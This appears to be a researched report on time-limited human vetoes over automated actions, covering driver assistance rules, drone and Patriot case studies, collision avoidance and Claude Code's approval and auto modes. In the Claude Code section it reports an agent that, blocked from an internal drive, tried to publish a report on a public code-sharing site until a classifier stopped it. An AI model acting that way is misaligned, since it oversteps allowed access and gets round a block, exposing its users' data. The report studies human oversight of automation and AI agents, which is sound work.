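A further revision, the 02 series, would let drivers keep their hands off the wheel on motorways while the system starts manoeuvres. On urban and rural roads, it would allow such manoeuvres with hands on the wheel. Governments adopted it in June 2026 (GlobalAutoRegs, *Highlights from WP.29 AC.1, AC.2 and AC.3 (June 2026)*, 2026). A blocking minority of countries can still object within six months of notification (European Commission, 2025), so the 02 series could take effect in December 2026 at the earliest.

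ETSC's *Briefing* (2026) objects that the new rules extend these manoeuvres to places such as roundabouts, junctions and pedestrian crossings. It argues that drivers there have little or no opportunity to override the car unless they already have a foot on the brake and react very fast. It adds that a camera can confirm that drivers are looking ahead but not that they are thinking about the road.

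Roundabouts are a stronger objection to a long veto window than motorways are. On a motorway, a car can usually stay in its lane for a few more seconds while the driver considers whether to overtake, so the manufacturer can lengthen the notice with little drawback. At a busy roundabout, a gap in the traffic may open and close within three seconds. A car that waited for a veto after finding a gap would often miss it, and to announce its intention any earlier, the car would have to predict a gap that did not yet exist.

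GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R171* (2026) reproduces the minutes of a January 2026 meeting of a UN working party, where some governments expressed doubts. China's representative asked whether anyone had evidence that the earlier versions were safe enough. The chair of the task force that drafted the changes replied that each phase had added new uses and was not meant to correct safety problems. Norway's representative welcomed the better monitoring of drivers but feared that combining hands-off driving with system-initiated manoeuvres would bring assisted driving too close to automated driving. The working party still approved the draft.

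The Dutch vehicle authority has meanwhile approved Tesla's driver-assistance system for use in the Netherlands under an exemption for technology that does not fit the EU's existing rules (ETSC, *Tesla approval pushes Europe towards a road safety cliff edge*). Extending the approval to the whole EU requires a vote by the member states, which might take place on 15 December 2026, according to ETSC's *Q&A* (2026).

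## The human's judgement within the window

A driver who looks up in time can stop a lane change, but this helps only if the lane change was wrong. In the veto model, j is the chance that a person who has noticed the warning recognises a wrong action. That chance depends mostly on whether the person has evidence the computer lacks, whether the computer gives a reason they can check, and whether they have recently made such decisions themselves.

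### What it takes to recognise a wrong action

A controller who has just heard a pilot report turbulence at the higher altitude can easily judge the 2,000-foot climb, because that report, which the computer never received, is enough to decide. The judgement is harder if the computer and the controller's screen both have the wrong altitude for a third aircraft and the climb leads towards it. Asking the third pilot over the radio would reveal the error, but it might take most of the veto window.

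A stated reason can show the controller what still needs checking. If the computer proposes only "Climb 2,000 feet", the controller has to guess what it took into account. Adding "no traffic above" suggests that it checked for other aircraft but not for weather. In *Guidance for Human-system Interfaces to Automatic Systems*, O'Hara, Higgins and colleagues (2010) say that displays in nuclear power plants should show the automation's goals, progress and reasoning. They also say that operators should be able to tell whether a fault lies in the automation or in the equipment it controls, as the Qantas pilots who doubted their cabin warning needed to do.

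These principles come from research on automation in general, not from tests of a timed veto. Giving a reason could also do harm, because a plausible explanation for a wrong climb may reassure a controller who would otherwise have checked it.

Signal detection theory, a standard way to model judgements under uncertainty, helps to separate good evidence from mere suspicion. Suppose that a supervisor sums up the case against each action as a score and vetoes any action whose score passes a threshold. The scores for right and wrong actions follow two bell curves of the same width, and d is the distance between their centres in standard deviations. If the supervisor always notices and responds in time, then

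j = Φ(d − z)

where z is the threshold, measured in standard deviations from the centre of the curve for right actions. A supervisor who vetoes 1 per cent of right actions has a z of 2.33, and one who vetoes 10 per cent has a z of 1.28.

| Quality of the evidence (d) | Wrong actions recognised if the supervisor vetoes 1% of right ones | Wrong actions recognised if the supervisor vetoes 10% of right ones |
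|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9% | 39% |
| 2 | 37% | 76% |
| 3 | 75% | 96% |

An organisation that tells its supervisors to be more suspicious moves them from the middle column to the right-hand one. If d is 2 and 2 per cent of actions are wrong, they would stop about 8 more of the 20 wrong actions in every 1,000, but would also block about 88 more of the 980 right ones. If a wrong action does 100 units of harm and a blocked right one does 20, as in the earlier example, the extra suspicion prevents about 780 units of harm and causes about 1,760. Raising d from 2 to 3 would stop almost as many extra wrong actions without blocking any more right ones.

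Better evidence usually takes time to gather. *Human Supervision of Multiple Autonomous Vehicles* (Ruff and Calhoun, 2013) reviews a series of US Air Force simulations, including one in which participants planned routes for one or three drones at three levels of automation. They took longer when automation was high, because the computer's routes were sometimes wrong and they spent time checking them. A designer who expected automation to speed up the decision would have given these participants too short a veto window.

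Another of the simulations tested ways to switch an operator from one drone's camera to another's. An automatic aid pulled back to a view from about 12,000 feet over the second drone and then zoomed in, instead of cutting directly to the new picture. Seeing the surroundings helped participants decide where to point the camera. But the transition took 7.5 seconds, which would use up half of a 15-second veto window before the operator had seen the new picture. Ruff and Calhoun suggest letting the operator control the wide view, which might let operators who already know the area move on sooner.

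### Practice at deciding

At the veto level, a supervisor can let a hundred proposals pass without deciding anything. If a controller gets six warnings an hour, each with a proposed action, and 2 per cent of those actions are wrong, the controller will see a wrong one about once per eight-hour shift. If only one action in 1,000 is wrong, the controller will see one about every 21 shifts. Better automation therefore gives the controller less practice at deciding when to veto.

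Endsley and Esin Kiris (1995), in *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation*, studied what happens when such a supervisor must decide unaided. Their participants did a navigation task with an expert system, a program that applies stored rules to choose an action. The conditions ranged from no automation to full automation, and in one the system acted unless the participant vetoed its choice. After the expert system failed, participants who had lost awareness of the situation took longer to decide.

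Endsley and Kiris attribute the loss of awareness mainly to people switching from working through the problem to passively watching the system do so. How much awareness participants lost depended heavily on their level of control. This supports keeping people involved in decisions, but a right to veto may not involve them much. People who wait for something to look odd instead of evaluating each proposal are nearly as passive as they would be under full automation.

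Slower decisions matter more when there is a time limit. If passive watching raised the median response time in the lognormal example from 8 seconds to 10, the share of controllers who answer within 15 seconds would fall from about 90 per cent to about 79 per cent.

The experiment is less informative about whether people can recognise a bad proposal, because its participants had to take over after the expert system had failed. Their task was like the controller's after forbidding the climb, when the two aircraft still need separating. It is easier to notice that a system has stopped than to notice that a system which still appears to work has chosen badly.

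O'Hara and colleagues suggest having operators work at various levels of automation so that they keep their skills. A control room could, for instance, switch to the approval level for an hour in each shift, or ask operators to choose a remedy before they see the computer's. Either would add back some of the labour that automation was meant to save.

### One operator and several drones

Most direct comparisons between approval and veto come from research on how many drones one person can supervise. In 2002, Heath Ruff, S. Narayanan and Mark Draper compared manual control, management by consent and management by exception, with up to four simulated drones. Management by consent, which corresponds to the approval level, produced the best performance and awareness.

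The evidence from their 2004 follow-up study is less clear. *Operator Scheduling Strategies in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs* (Cummings and Mitchell) reports that the later study found no difference, but *Automation Architecture for Single Operator, Multiple UAV Command and Control* (Cummings, Bruni and colleagues, 2007) cites both studies as showing that consent was superior. The disagreement is odd because Cummings and Mitchell worked on both reviews, and it would be unwise to treat the second study as confirming the first.

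Cummings and Mitchell also object that the two studies assigned a single level of automation to each whole system. A drone has to stay in the air, follow a route and carry out a mission, and a computer can have a different degree of authority over each task. If a system labelled "management by exception" does badly, the label does not show which task caused the trouble.

They avoided this problem in their own experiment, the one Mitchell and colleagues describe in the report discussed earlier. The drones always flew themselves, and every participant had the same navigation aids. Only the support for managing the mission varied. Participants at the three lower levels had to arm and fire each drone's weapons by hand. At the veto level, the computer did both once a drone had reached its assigned target within the scheduled time.

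Up to 30 seconds before the computer armed or fired a weapon, a box appeared beside the drone's timeline. The box, yellow for arming and red for firing, named the target and counted down the seconds. The participant could veto the action during that time. The computer checked the drone's position, its weapon and the clock, but the participant was responsible for deciding whether the strike was still appropriate.

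During each half-hour session, headquarters withdrew some targets from the orders and announced this with a red text message and a sound. Like the controller who hears about turbulence, participants therefore had evidence that the computer had not used. But they had to connect a message about a target with a box that might appear minutes later, while they rerouted drones around new threats and answered questions from commanders. The box did not show whether headquarters had withdrawn the target.

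Twelve people took part, three at each level, after 90 to 120 minutes of training. Each did one quiet session, with seven unexpected events, and one busy session, with 13. Together they struck one withdrawn target in the quiet sessions and seven in the busy ones. Each person nominally had two chances to make this mistake in the quiet session and three in the busy one, so the error rates were about 4 and 19 per cent respectively. These rates are approximate because a participant whose drone never reached a withdrawn target could not strike it.

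In their report's summary, Mitchell and colleagues single out management by exception for its wrong strikes, but their detailed results give this less support. The differences between levels were not statistically significant, and participants at the manual level, who fired by hand, also made more wrong strikes than those at the two middle levels.

Three people per level were too few to settle the question. In the busy sessions, the group at the veto level had about nine chances to strike a withdrawn target. Suppose it had struck three, and another group with nine chances had struck one. If the levels were equally safe and each chance was independent, a split at least that uneven would still occur more than half the time.

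Cummings and Mitchell suspect that complacency caused the wrong strikes at the veto level, but it cannot explain those at the manual level, where nothing fired until the participant pressed a button. Overload explains the wrong strikes at both levels, and seven of the eight came in the busy sessions. A person who has forgotten that a target is off the list will order the strike, approve it or fail to veto it, depending on the level of automation.

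An observer rated participants at the veto level highest for understanding what was happening at the moment, probably because they had fewer buttons to press and more time to watch. But they were no better than other participants at predicting what would happen next. An operator needs both abilities to veto a strike, since they have to realise now that one 20 seconds away will be wrong.

The veto level's advantage in overall score was significant only in the busy sessions, and only against the next lower level tested. At that lower level the computer only gave advice about the schedule, so the result does not compare veto with approval, although Cummings and Mitchell treat it as roughly that comparison. Mitchell and colleagues left out the approval level because they considered it similar to those they included.

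One overloaded participant concentrated on two drones at a time and missed three targets. Another tried to supervise all four, left one circling a target for nearly five minutes, and missed six targets. Cummings and Mitchell conclude that neglecting some drones for a while was the better strategy.

Concentrating on the drones with the most urgent problems is a better strategy when a neglected drone waits for instructions. At the veto level, a drone fires on schedule whether or not anyone is watching it, so an operator who ignores two of four drones has in effect approved every strike they make. The neglected drones may well include one that is heading for a withdrawn target.

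Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, later estimated how much lost awareness limits the number of drones a person can supervise. Even under management by exception, accounting for this loss reduced the estimate by 36 per cent, so an operator who could supposedly supervise ten drones could supervise only six. Even when automation takes over the firing, a person still has to notice when the plan no longer fits the orders.

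### When people approve without judging

Requiring an operator's approval does not guarantee that the operator has thought about the decision. Cummings, Bruni and colleagues describe a system by Dunlap and others in which drones proposed targets and routes, and the operator accepted the proposals, rejected them or suggested alternatives. The proposals were usually right, and in one experiment operators became used to accepting them. At higher levels of automation, operators attacked more objects that were not targets.

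Automation bias is the tendency to rely on a computer's recommendation without looking for evidence against it. It weakens approval and the error-trapping step as well as the veto.

Mixing levels of automation can cause another kind of mistake. Ruff and Calhoun report experiments in which participants assigned tasks to drones and then rerouted the drones to do them. Participants worked faster when both jobs had a similar level of automation than when only one was highly automated. Performance was again better with similar levels in a later experiment with a heavier workload. Ruff and Calhoun attribute the difference to participants misremembering how the automation was configured.

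These experiments compared low with high automation rather than approval with veto. The problem could be worse in a system that uses both approval and veto, because silence would block some actions and allow others. Suppose a controller must approve changes of altitude but can only veto changes of speed. A controller who confuses the two may ignore a bad speed change, believing that it won't happen without approval, or ignore a good climb, believing that the computer will go ahead with it.

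### A recent comparison with AI

A May 2026 experiment gives some idea of how people respond when software makes more of the choices in office work. In *The Impact of AI Execution Autonomy on User Task Performance*, a student project at a private university in Göttingen, Qasemzadeh (2026) asked people to register for a valid set of exams on a website. The website assigned each person to one of three versions, and 160 people started the task.

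In the manual version, people chose the exams and the software only checked that they had followed the rules. In the second version, the software suggested a set of exams that people could edit. In the third, called "execution", the software chose the exams, and people could accept the set, reject it or ask for another. People finished faster, made fewer errors and gave up less often with the second and third versions than with the manual one.

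The share of people who intervened at all did not differ significantly between the versions. People who had help intervened fewer times, and more of their interventions were rejections or overrides instead of edits. On this evidence, people still intervene when software makes the choice.

Despite its name, the "execution" version resembles the approval level, because it had no countdown and no exam took effect just because a person failed to reject it. The experiment also did not test whether people could recognise a bad choice. It counted only breaches of the website's rules as errors, so a valid timetable that clashed with a student's job would not count as one.

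The experiment could easily be adapted to test the veto level. The software could register students for its chosen exams after 30 seconds unless they objected, and some of the timetables could be wrong for reasons only the student knew. A second group would see the same timetables but have to approve them. Comparing how many wrong timetables each group let through, and how many right ones it blocked, would show how judgement changes when silence counts as approval. Neither the drone experiments nor this one made that comparison with enough people to give a firm answer.

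### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

Patriot is a US Army air defence system that can engage both aircraft and missiles. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriot batteries shot down two allied aircraft, a British Tornado and an American F/A-18, killing three people. Cummings, Bruni and colleagues present the shootdowns as failures of management by exception. In their account, operators had about 15 seconds to veto the computer's choice, relied on displays that were confusing and often wrong, and lacked training in a very complex system.

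The official findings on the Tornado support the criticism of the training, but not the description of the veto. On 22 March, the aircraft was descending towards its base in Kuwait when a Patriot computer classified it as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar and so would have threatened the battery. The Tornado should have identified itself by answering a coded radio signal, but its equipment for this was not working. The equipment had probably lost power, although it appeared normal to the Tornado's crew (FlightGlobal, 2004).

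Caplin (2004), a British defence minister, told Parliament that the battery had misidentified the Tornado and engaged it while following its rules for self-defence. *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that the US investigation also found that the crew had fired in accordance with existing procedures. Both accounts describe people deciding to fire rather than failing to stop a computer from firing.

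The crew also had more time than is usually reported. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Military Aircraft Accident Summary* says they had about one minute to decide whether to engage, four times the 15 seconds that Cummings, Bruni and colleagues mention. That figure comes from a 2003 US Army report, and the passage in which Cummings, Bruni and colleagues cite it wrongly dates the shootdowns to 2004. It does not describe the crew's decision to fire on the Tornado, though it may be right for some other threat or mode of operation.

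The British inquiry lists autonomous operation of the battery as a contributory factor. This means that the battery was working without its usual links to headquarters and other units, because its communications equipment had not yet arrived. The crew therefore lacked the wider picture of the airspace that might have helped them recognise a friendly aircraft. The word "autonomous" has probably added to the confusion, because it can suggest that the computer fired by itself.

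The crew therefore had very little evidence that was independent of the computer's conclusion. The computer showed a hostile missile, the aircraft did not answer as a friend, and the crew had nobody else's radar picture to check this against. In the signal detection model, d was small. A crew in that position can avoid shooting down friendly aircraft by becoming more reluctant to fire, but it will then also be slower to fire at real missiles.

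More time might still have helped by bringing new evidence. The British inquiry concluded that the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado if the crew had delayed firing, because the aircraft's flight path was changing. This resembles NASA's example of software that corrects its choice of landing site if nobody commits to the choice too early. But the crew could not know that waiting was safe, and waiting might have killed them if the target had been a real missile.

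Patriot crews were trained to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. The training concentrated on recognising generic threats instead of the ones they might meet in Iraq, and gave little attention to identifying false alarms. The computer's criteria for identifying an anti-radiation missile were also too broad for the known Iraqi threat, so the system was prone to false alarms that crews had little practice at catching.

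The F/A-18 shootdown is less useful for understanding the veto. Cummings, Bruni and colleagues again describe management by exception, but the AI Incident Database lists the aircraft as shot down "upon approval to fire" in the title of its entry. The title is thin evidence, but it suggests that a person gave permission. Until a fuller official account settles the matter, neither shootdown is a safe example of a timed veto that failed.

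In *Patriot Wars* (2017), Hawley, an engineering psychologist who has worked on Patriot and other air defence systems for more than 35 years, argues that people are poor at the monitoring and intervention that supervising automation demands. A minute to decide was little help to a crew that could see only what the computer showed them. Drills in which the computer sometimes labels a friendly aircraft as a missile would give crews practice at rejecting its labels, but crews would also need a working link to someone who could tell them what the aircraft was.

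## Stopping the action

In the veto model, s is the chance that a timely veto prevents the action. It depends on whether the system responds to the veto and on how much of the action remains to be stopped. For example, a controller may notice the warning, judge the climb wrong and press the veto button in time, but the aircraft may still climb because the button has failed or the computer has already sent the instruction.

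### Cancelling, interrupting and reversing

A person who objects may be able to cancel an action before it starts, interrupt it midway, or reverse it afterwards, but sometimes none of these is possible.

| What the human can still do | An aircraft told to climb | A program deleting old files |
|---|---|---|
| Cancel | The computer has not sent the instruction | The program has listed the files but deleted none |
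| Interrupt | The aircraft is climbing and can level off | Half of the files are gone |
| Reverse | The aircraft has climbed and can descend again | All the files are gone, but there is a backup |
| None of these | Turbulence has already injured passengers | All the files are gone, and there is no backup |

Level 6 gives the human a chance to cancel an action before it starts, but doesn't guarantee a way to interrupt it afterwards. Interrupting can be risky because a half-finished action can be worse than a finished one or none. An aircraft that levels off after climbing 1,000 feet may be at the same height as traffic it would otherwise have climbed past. A program that stops while moving money may have taken it from one account without adding it to the other. Database software can treat the two steps as one, so that if the transfer fails midway, the money is returned to the first account.

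Very short actions leave no time to interrupt. A controller who needs eight seconds to respond can interrupt a climb that takes a minute, but a program may delete a folder in half a second. For actions this short, the designer has to provide a veto window beforehand or a way to undo the action afterwards. Gmail's "Undo Send" is a veto window, since it holds a message for up to 30 seconds before sending it and cannot retrieve it afterwards.

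### When undoing works better than a veto

If people can reverse an action cheaply, letting the computer act first may be safer than giving them a few seconds to object. In the earlier loss example, 2 per cent of the computer's actions were wrong, a wrong action caused a loss of 100 units, and blocking a right one caused a loss of 20. Suppose that the computer now acts at once and reports what it has done, and that the human has an hour to reverse it. A wrong action that the human reverses causes a loss of only 10. If r is the chance that the human reverses a wrong action, and the human also reverses 1 per cent of right ones, the expected loss per action is

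0.02 × [100(1 − r) + 10r] + 0.98 × 0.01 × 20

If the human reverses half of the wrong actions, the loss at the inform-after level is 1.30, compared with 1.58 for the longer veto window and 2.09 for the shorter one. In this example, the inform-after level gives a lower loss than the shorter window if the human reverses more than about 6 per cent of wrong actions, and a lower loss than the longer window if the human reverses more than about 35 per cent.

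A designer could also offer a veto window first and a chance to reverse the action later. But the shorter window stops only about a tenth of wrong actions, and with reversal available, each of those would cause an average loss of 55 instead of 100. Adding the window would prevent about 0.11 units of loss per action, while waiting and wrongful vetoes would add about 0.30.

These results hold only if reversing an action undoes nearly all of its harm. If a reversed action still did 80 units of harm, the loss would be 2.00, the same as when the computer acts at once and nobody can repair anything.

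### Automatic ground collision avoidance

The US Air Force's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) takes control of a fighter aircraft that is about to hit the ground. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, flying an undamaged aircraft into the ground accounted for 75 per cent of F-16 pilot deaths, often because the pilot was disoriented or unconscious. The Air Force had put six warning systems on the F-16 without changing the accident rate. An unconscious pilot could not respond to a warning, and conscious pilots found the early warnings so annoying that they ignored them or switched them off.

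Auto GCAS continually compares the aircraft's predicted recovery path with a digital map of the terrain. As the danger grows, two chevrons move towards each other on the pilot's head-up display, and a warning sounds. If the pilot does not recover the aircraft, the computer rolls the wings level, pulls up at five times the force of gravity, and returns control to the pilot.

To decide when the computer should step in, engineers had test pilots fly towards terrain and pull up when they reached the limit of their comfort. Lyons, Ho and colleagues (2015) explain in *Trust-Based Analysis of an Air Force Collision Avoidance System* that the pilots also rated their anxiety, to show whether they had pulled up earlier or later than they meant to. The result was a "nuisance budget", the time between when pilots would no longer resent an automatic recovery and the last moment one could still clear the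 ground.

Koltai, Ho and colleagues state in *Influence of Cultural, Organizational, and Automation Capability on Human Automation Trust* that the system acts when the pilot has 1.5 seconds left to react. Air & Space Forces Magazine reports that it acts later, with 0.25 to 0.8 seconds left. Either way, a pilot who has not begun to recover has almost no time to think. But a conscious pilot who knew about the danger would normally have pulled up by then, so doing nothing is strong evidence that the pilot needs help.

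The pilot keeps some control. Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* mentions an override function, and pilots can switch the system off. They can also add their own input to the recovery. The first pilot the system saved also pulled back on the stick, reaching 7 g and recovering at a higher altitude than the computer would have managed alone.

Lockheed Martin credits Auto GCAS with saving 13 pilots and 12 F-16s since late 2014, though this count is now several years old. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* gives an earlier count of 12 pilots and 11 aircraft. The laboratory states that the system can prevent 98 per cent of deaths from ground collisions. Lyons and colleagues describe that figure as a design goal based on past accidents, so it is not a success rate measured in service.

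The evidence on unwanted activations is weaker. Fifteen test pilots took part in interviews, and Koltai and colleagues report that pilots said the system did not step in sooner than they would have. This is encouraging, but the interviews did not count unnecessary pull-ups in ordinary squadrons. The designers ranked three rules in order of priority: do no harm, do not impede the pilot, and avoid collisions. Putting collisions last implies that they would accept failing to prevent a few crashes to avoid interfering with many safe flights, since pilots who found the system a nuisance could switch it off and lose its protection.

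An unnecessary pull-up can ruin an attack run, but the pilot usually regains control within seconds, whereas a crash is permanent. This difference is a better justification for letting the computer act than the short warning it gives, because an unconscious pilot cannot use the warning.

### Soft and hard protection

When a computer acts to block what a driver is doing, *To What Extent May Assistance Systems Correct and Prevent 'Erroneous' Behaviour* (Inagaki, 2011) calls this soft protection if the driver can override it and hard protection if the driver cannot. In Inagaki and Sheridan's lane-change example, stiffening the wheel is soft protection and blocking the steering is hard protection.

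In *Design and Evaluation of Adaptive Collision Avoidance Systems*, Muslim and Itoh compared the two in a driving simulator. They put 40 drivers into four groups of ten, and each driver met four kinds of hazard while changing lanes. The systems could detect all four kinds of hazard.

| Help given to the driver | Collisions in 40 hazardous lane changes |
|---|---|
| None | 27 |
| Soft protection: the wheel becomes stiffer | 10 |
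| Adaptive: the computer steers only for hazards in the blind spot, and otherwise stiffens the wheel | 5 |
| Hard protection: the computer takes over the steering | 0 |

The experiment's design favoured hard protection because the computer could detect every hazard. In an earlier experiment with 48 other drivers, the systems could detect only cars in the blind spot. Some drivers met a fast car approaching from behind. Others abandoned a lane change to avoid a car in the blind spot, and then the car ahead stopped suddenly. Drivers collided in 39 of 96 cases with soft protection and 43 of 96 with hard protection, which is practically no difference.

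Inagaki (2018) gives a similar example. A petrol tanker brakes suddenly, and the driver behind, who is too close to stop, swerves towards the next lane without checking for traffic. If another car is approaching in that lane, hard protection keeps the driver's car heading straight for the tanker. Soft protection allows the swerve, but the driver might lose time struggling with a steering wheel that has become stiff for no obvious reason.

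The adaptive system is a sensible compromise because it gives the computer full control only where the driver cannot see. It did worse than hard protection in the experiment, but drivers trusted it more. It also gives drivers a better chance when they have seen something the computer has missed.

Muslim and Itoh then trained 42 drivers to use the adaptive system. They had 77 collisions in 168 cases without help, 26 when they first used the system, and then eight and finally none over two days of practical training. The study had no comparison group that simply repeated the drives, so some of the improvement may have come from learning what the hazards were.

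It is less clear whether drivers will accept hard protection. In the experiments Inagaki and Sheridan reported, drivers did not fully accept having their steering blocked. But *Design of a Steering Protection System for Collision Avoidance in Lane-change* (Itoh and Inagaki, 2012) reports that hard protection was as acceptable as soft protection or a warning.

"Soft" can also describe very different amounts of resistance. Muslim and Itoh's stiffest wheel resisted with a torque of 9.6 newton metres. Overcoming that takes about 50 newtons at the rim of a steering wheel 38 centimetres across, which is the most force that UN Regulation 171 allows for overriding a car's manoeuvre. *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control* (2026) describes a simulator in which a torque above 0.2 newton metres took all authority from the automation. That is about one newton at the rim,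 so a driver might take over by accident. The automation regained authority once the driver's torque had stayed below the threshold for more than a second. Lowering the force makes it easier for a driver to veto, but probably also leads to more unintended vetoes.

### NASA's rule on irreversible commands

For spacecraft, NASA's *10.0 Crew Interfaces* requires the system to get an operator's confirmation before it completes a critical, hazardous, irreversible or destructive command. If the operator does not answer, the system does not complete the command. If the same rule applied to actions the computer chose itself, it would put the riskiest ones at the approval level instead of allowing a veto window.

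NASA gives a narrower reason for requiring confirmation, which is to keep crew members from issuing a dangerous command by accident, for instance by touching the wrong control. The crew member has normally chosen the command already and only has to check that they meant it. Someone who confirms a computer's choice has to judge whether it is right, which takes more time and information.

A rule that the pilot must confirm critical commands would be fatal in Auto GCAS, because an unconscious pilot cannot confirm a 5 g pull-up near the ground. The rule suits a command such as jettisoning equipment, which is permanent and can usually wait.

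Two of NASA's other requirements would make a stop button more reliable. The crew must be able to start automated emergency responses without relying on a display, for example with a fixed button on a panel. A stop button needs the same independence, because one on a screen might freeze along with the software it is supposed to stop. NASA also requires prompt feedback when a crew member operates a control, because people who see no response tend to repeat the command. A controller who presses "veto" and sees nothing change may press again, and if the second press cancels the first, the climb will go ahead.

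### Permission and interruption in AI agents

AI agents that write software can send, delete or publish things within seconds. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, edits files and runs commands for its user. Until August 2026 it worked at the approval level by default, which meant that it asked permission before each action and did not act if the user did not answer. Users could also let it run without asking and interrupt it if they saw a problem. The agent then carried on unless the user stopped it, which was a loose form of management by exception with no veto window.

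Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) shows that as users gained experience with Claude Code, they moved from approving each action towards letting it act and interrupting it. People who had used it fewer than 50 times gave it full automatic approval in about 20 per cent of sessions, which rose to over 40 per cent by 750 sessions. Interruptions also rose, from 5 per cent of turns among new users to about 9 per cent among experienced ones. A turn is a stretch of work that ends when the agent finishes, asks a question or is interrupted.

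Anthropic interprets this as a change from approving each step to watching and stepping in when necessary. That may be right, but an interruption is not necessarily an effective veto. Users most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or corrections (32 per cent of interruptions). Another 17 per cent were because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. These categories do not show how often users stopped a harmful command before it ran.

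Watching also gets harder as the work gets longer. The median Claude Code turn took about 45 seconds, but by early January 2026 one turn in a thousand lasted more than 45 minutes, and few people will watch every command for that long. The agent can also stop itself to ask for clarification, though this catches problems only when it recognises that it is unsure. On the most complex tasks, Claude Code asked more than twice as often as on the simplest, and more often than users interrupted it.

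In August, Anthropic made "auto mode" the default in Claude Code for most individual and team subscribers (*Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, 2026). An automated classifier checks each action and blocks those that look irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's environment. Other actions go ahead without the user's approval. When the classifier blocks an action, the agent tries another approach or asks the user. If the classifier blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking permission.

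Anthropic made the change partly because users were approving 97 per cent of permission requests. Most requests were probably harmless, so a high approval rate was to be expected. To find out whether people were reading the requests, Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers work on a coding task and replaced one request with a clearly dangerous command. The testers rejected 13.6 per cent of these commands, while the classifier blocked 89 per cent of them. The testers' rejection rate fell from about 17 per cent early in a session to about 5 per cent after 50 or more requests.

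The detailed results also show that a human would add little to the classifier. The classifier missed 116 of the dangerous commands, and the testers caught only six of those, so using both would have raised the share caught from 89.0 to 89.6 per cent. The testers would have caught about 16 of the 116 if their mistakes had been independent of the classifier's, so the commands it missed seem to have been harder for people too.

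The testers were not working on their own projects and had less to lose than real users, so the experiment may understate how careful people are. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in longer uninterrupted sessions. But its figures from real use are consistent with the experiment's results. Among sessions that its safety systems had flagged, 6.3 per cent of those with manual approval contained a serious harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4 per cent in auto mode. Users were not randomly assigned to the modes, so different kinds of work could explain some of the gap. Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about AI tools, accepts that constant requests for approval do not make people safe, but points out that 11 per cent of the dangerous actions would still have got through.

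None of the modes that Anthropic describes gives the user a countdown before an action. It would be simple to hold an agent's email for 30 seconds or a deletion for ten minutes so that the user could cancel it. But users who miss dangerous commands when they must answer a request would probably miss more if they could ignore it. A user who had left the desk would not see the countdown. A delay is more useful if it lasts until the user is likely to return, or if another check runs in the meantime.

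Asking people less often about more important decisions might work better. Users rejected 39 per cent of the plans Claude Code presented, compared with 3 per cent of individual requests. Some of those rejections were surely matters of taste, but they suggest that people do read plans. In Anthropic's February study, only 0.8 per cent of nearly a million actions by agents appeared irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. If software recognised 95 per cent of irreversible actions and wrongly flagged 1 per cent of the others, asking for approval only for flagged actions would produce about 18 requests per 1,000 actions. An AI model estimated the 0.8 per cent by looking at each action in isolation, so the real number could be quite different.

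Whether an action is reversible can depend on the state of the user's files. The command "git reset --hard" returns a programmer's files to a previously saved version, which does little harm if all the work is saved but destroys any unsaved changes. Claude Code's classifier therefore gets information about unsaved changes before it evaluates the command. Publishing is harder to undo, because others may copy the material before anyone removes it. At Anthropic, an agent that could not upload a report to an internal drive tried to put it on a public code-sharing site instead, but the classifier blocked the attempt.

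### Who may stop the machine

The person watching a system may not have the authority to stop it. In Claude Code, an organisation's administrators can set the default mode for everyone or turn auto mode off. They can also add "hard denies", actions that the classifier must block even if a user asks for them. A user can usually get round a hard deny by leaving auto mode or running the command personally.

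Drivers can also be responsible for a car without having full authority over it. The international Convention on Road Traffic, as Inagaki (2011) quotes it, requires drivers to have their vehicles under control "in all circumstances". Hard protection takes away some of that control, but the driver remains legally in charge. If it prevents the driver from swerving and the car hits the tanker, it would be unfair to blame the driver for not swerving.

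People who do have the authority may be afraid to use it. In the earlier example, a veto was worthwhile if the chance that the action was wrong exceeded one in six. Suppose an employer punishes a wrongful veto as severely as a failure to stop a wrong action. A supervisor who wants to avoid punishment will then veto only if the action is more likely wrong than right. If the employer punishes wrongful vetoes five times as severely as failures to stop wrong actions, the supervisor will veto only if that chance exceeds five in six, and many harmful actions will go ahead.

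A correct veto can also look like a mistake. If a controller forbids the climb because of reported turbulence, the aircraft avoids the turbulence and nobody finds out how bad it was, but everyone sees the delay. An organisation that wants useful vetoes therefore has to record what the supervisor knew at the time and judge the veto by that. Many airlines similarly promise not to punish pilots who abandon an approach and go around, even if the landing would have been safe.

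## Whether a time-limited veto counts as human control

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014 under a UN treaty, the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. Many accept that weapons should stay under "meaningful human control", but they disagree about what makes control meaningful. One of the hardest cases is a system in which a human can only veto the computer's choice of target.

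### Sharkey's case against the veto

Noel Sharkey, a roboticist, chaired the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, a group of academics who want limits on autonomous weapons. His *Guidelines for the human control of weapons systems* (2018) adapted research on supervisory control into five levels of human control over weapons.

| Sharkey's level | What the human does | His verdict |
|---|---|---|
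| 1 | Deliberates about a target before starting any attack | Ideal |
| 2 | Chooses from the program's list of targets | Acceptable with enough time to deliberate |
| 3 | Approves the program's choice before the attack | Unacceptable |
| 4 | Has a restricted time to veto the program's choice | Unacceptable |
| 5 | Nothing | Unacceptable |

His level 4 is the veto level, in nearly the same words that Sheridan used, and his level 3 is the approval level.

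Sharkey's first reason comes from psychology. People reason either quickly and automatically or slowly and deliberately, and under time pressure they can only do the first. When people reason quickly, they settle on an answer without looking for alternatives, favour whatever someone has suggested, and ignore missing evidence. In his example, a man firing a rifle looks like a hostile fighter, but a glance around would show that he is shooting at a wolf hunting his goats. An operator who has ten seconds to object, and already sees the computer's label on the screen, may never look around.

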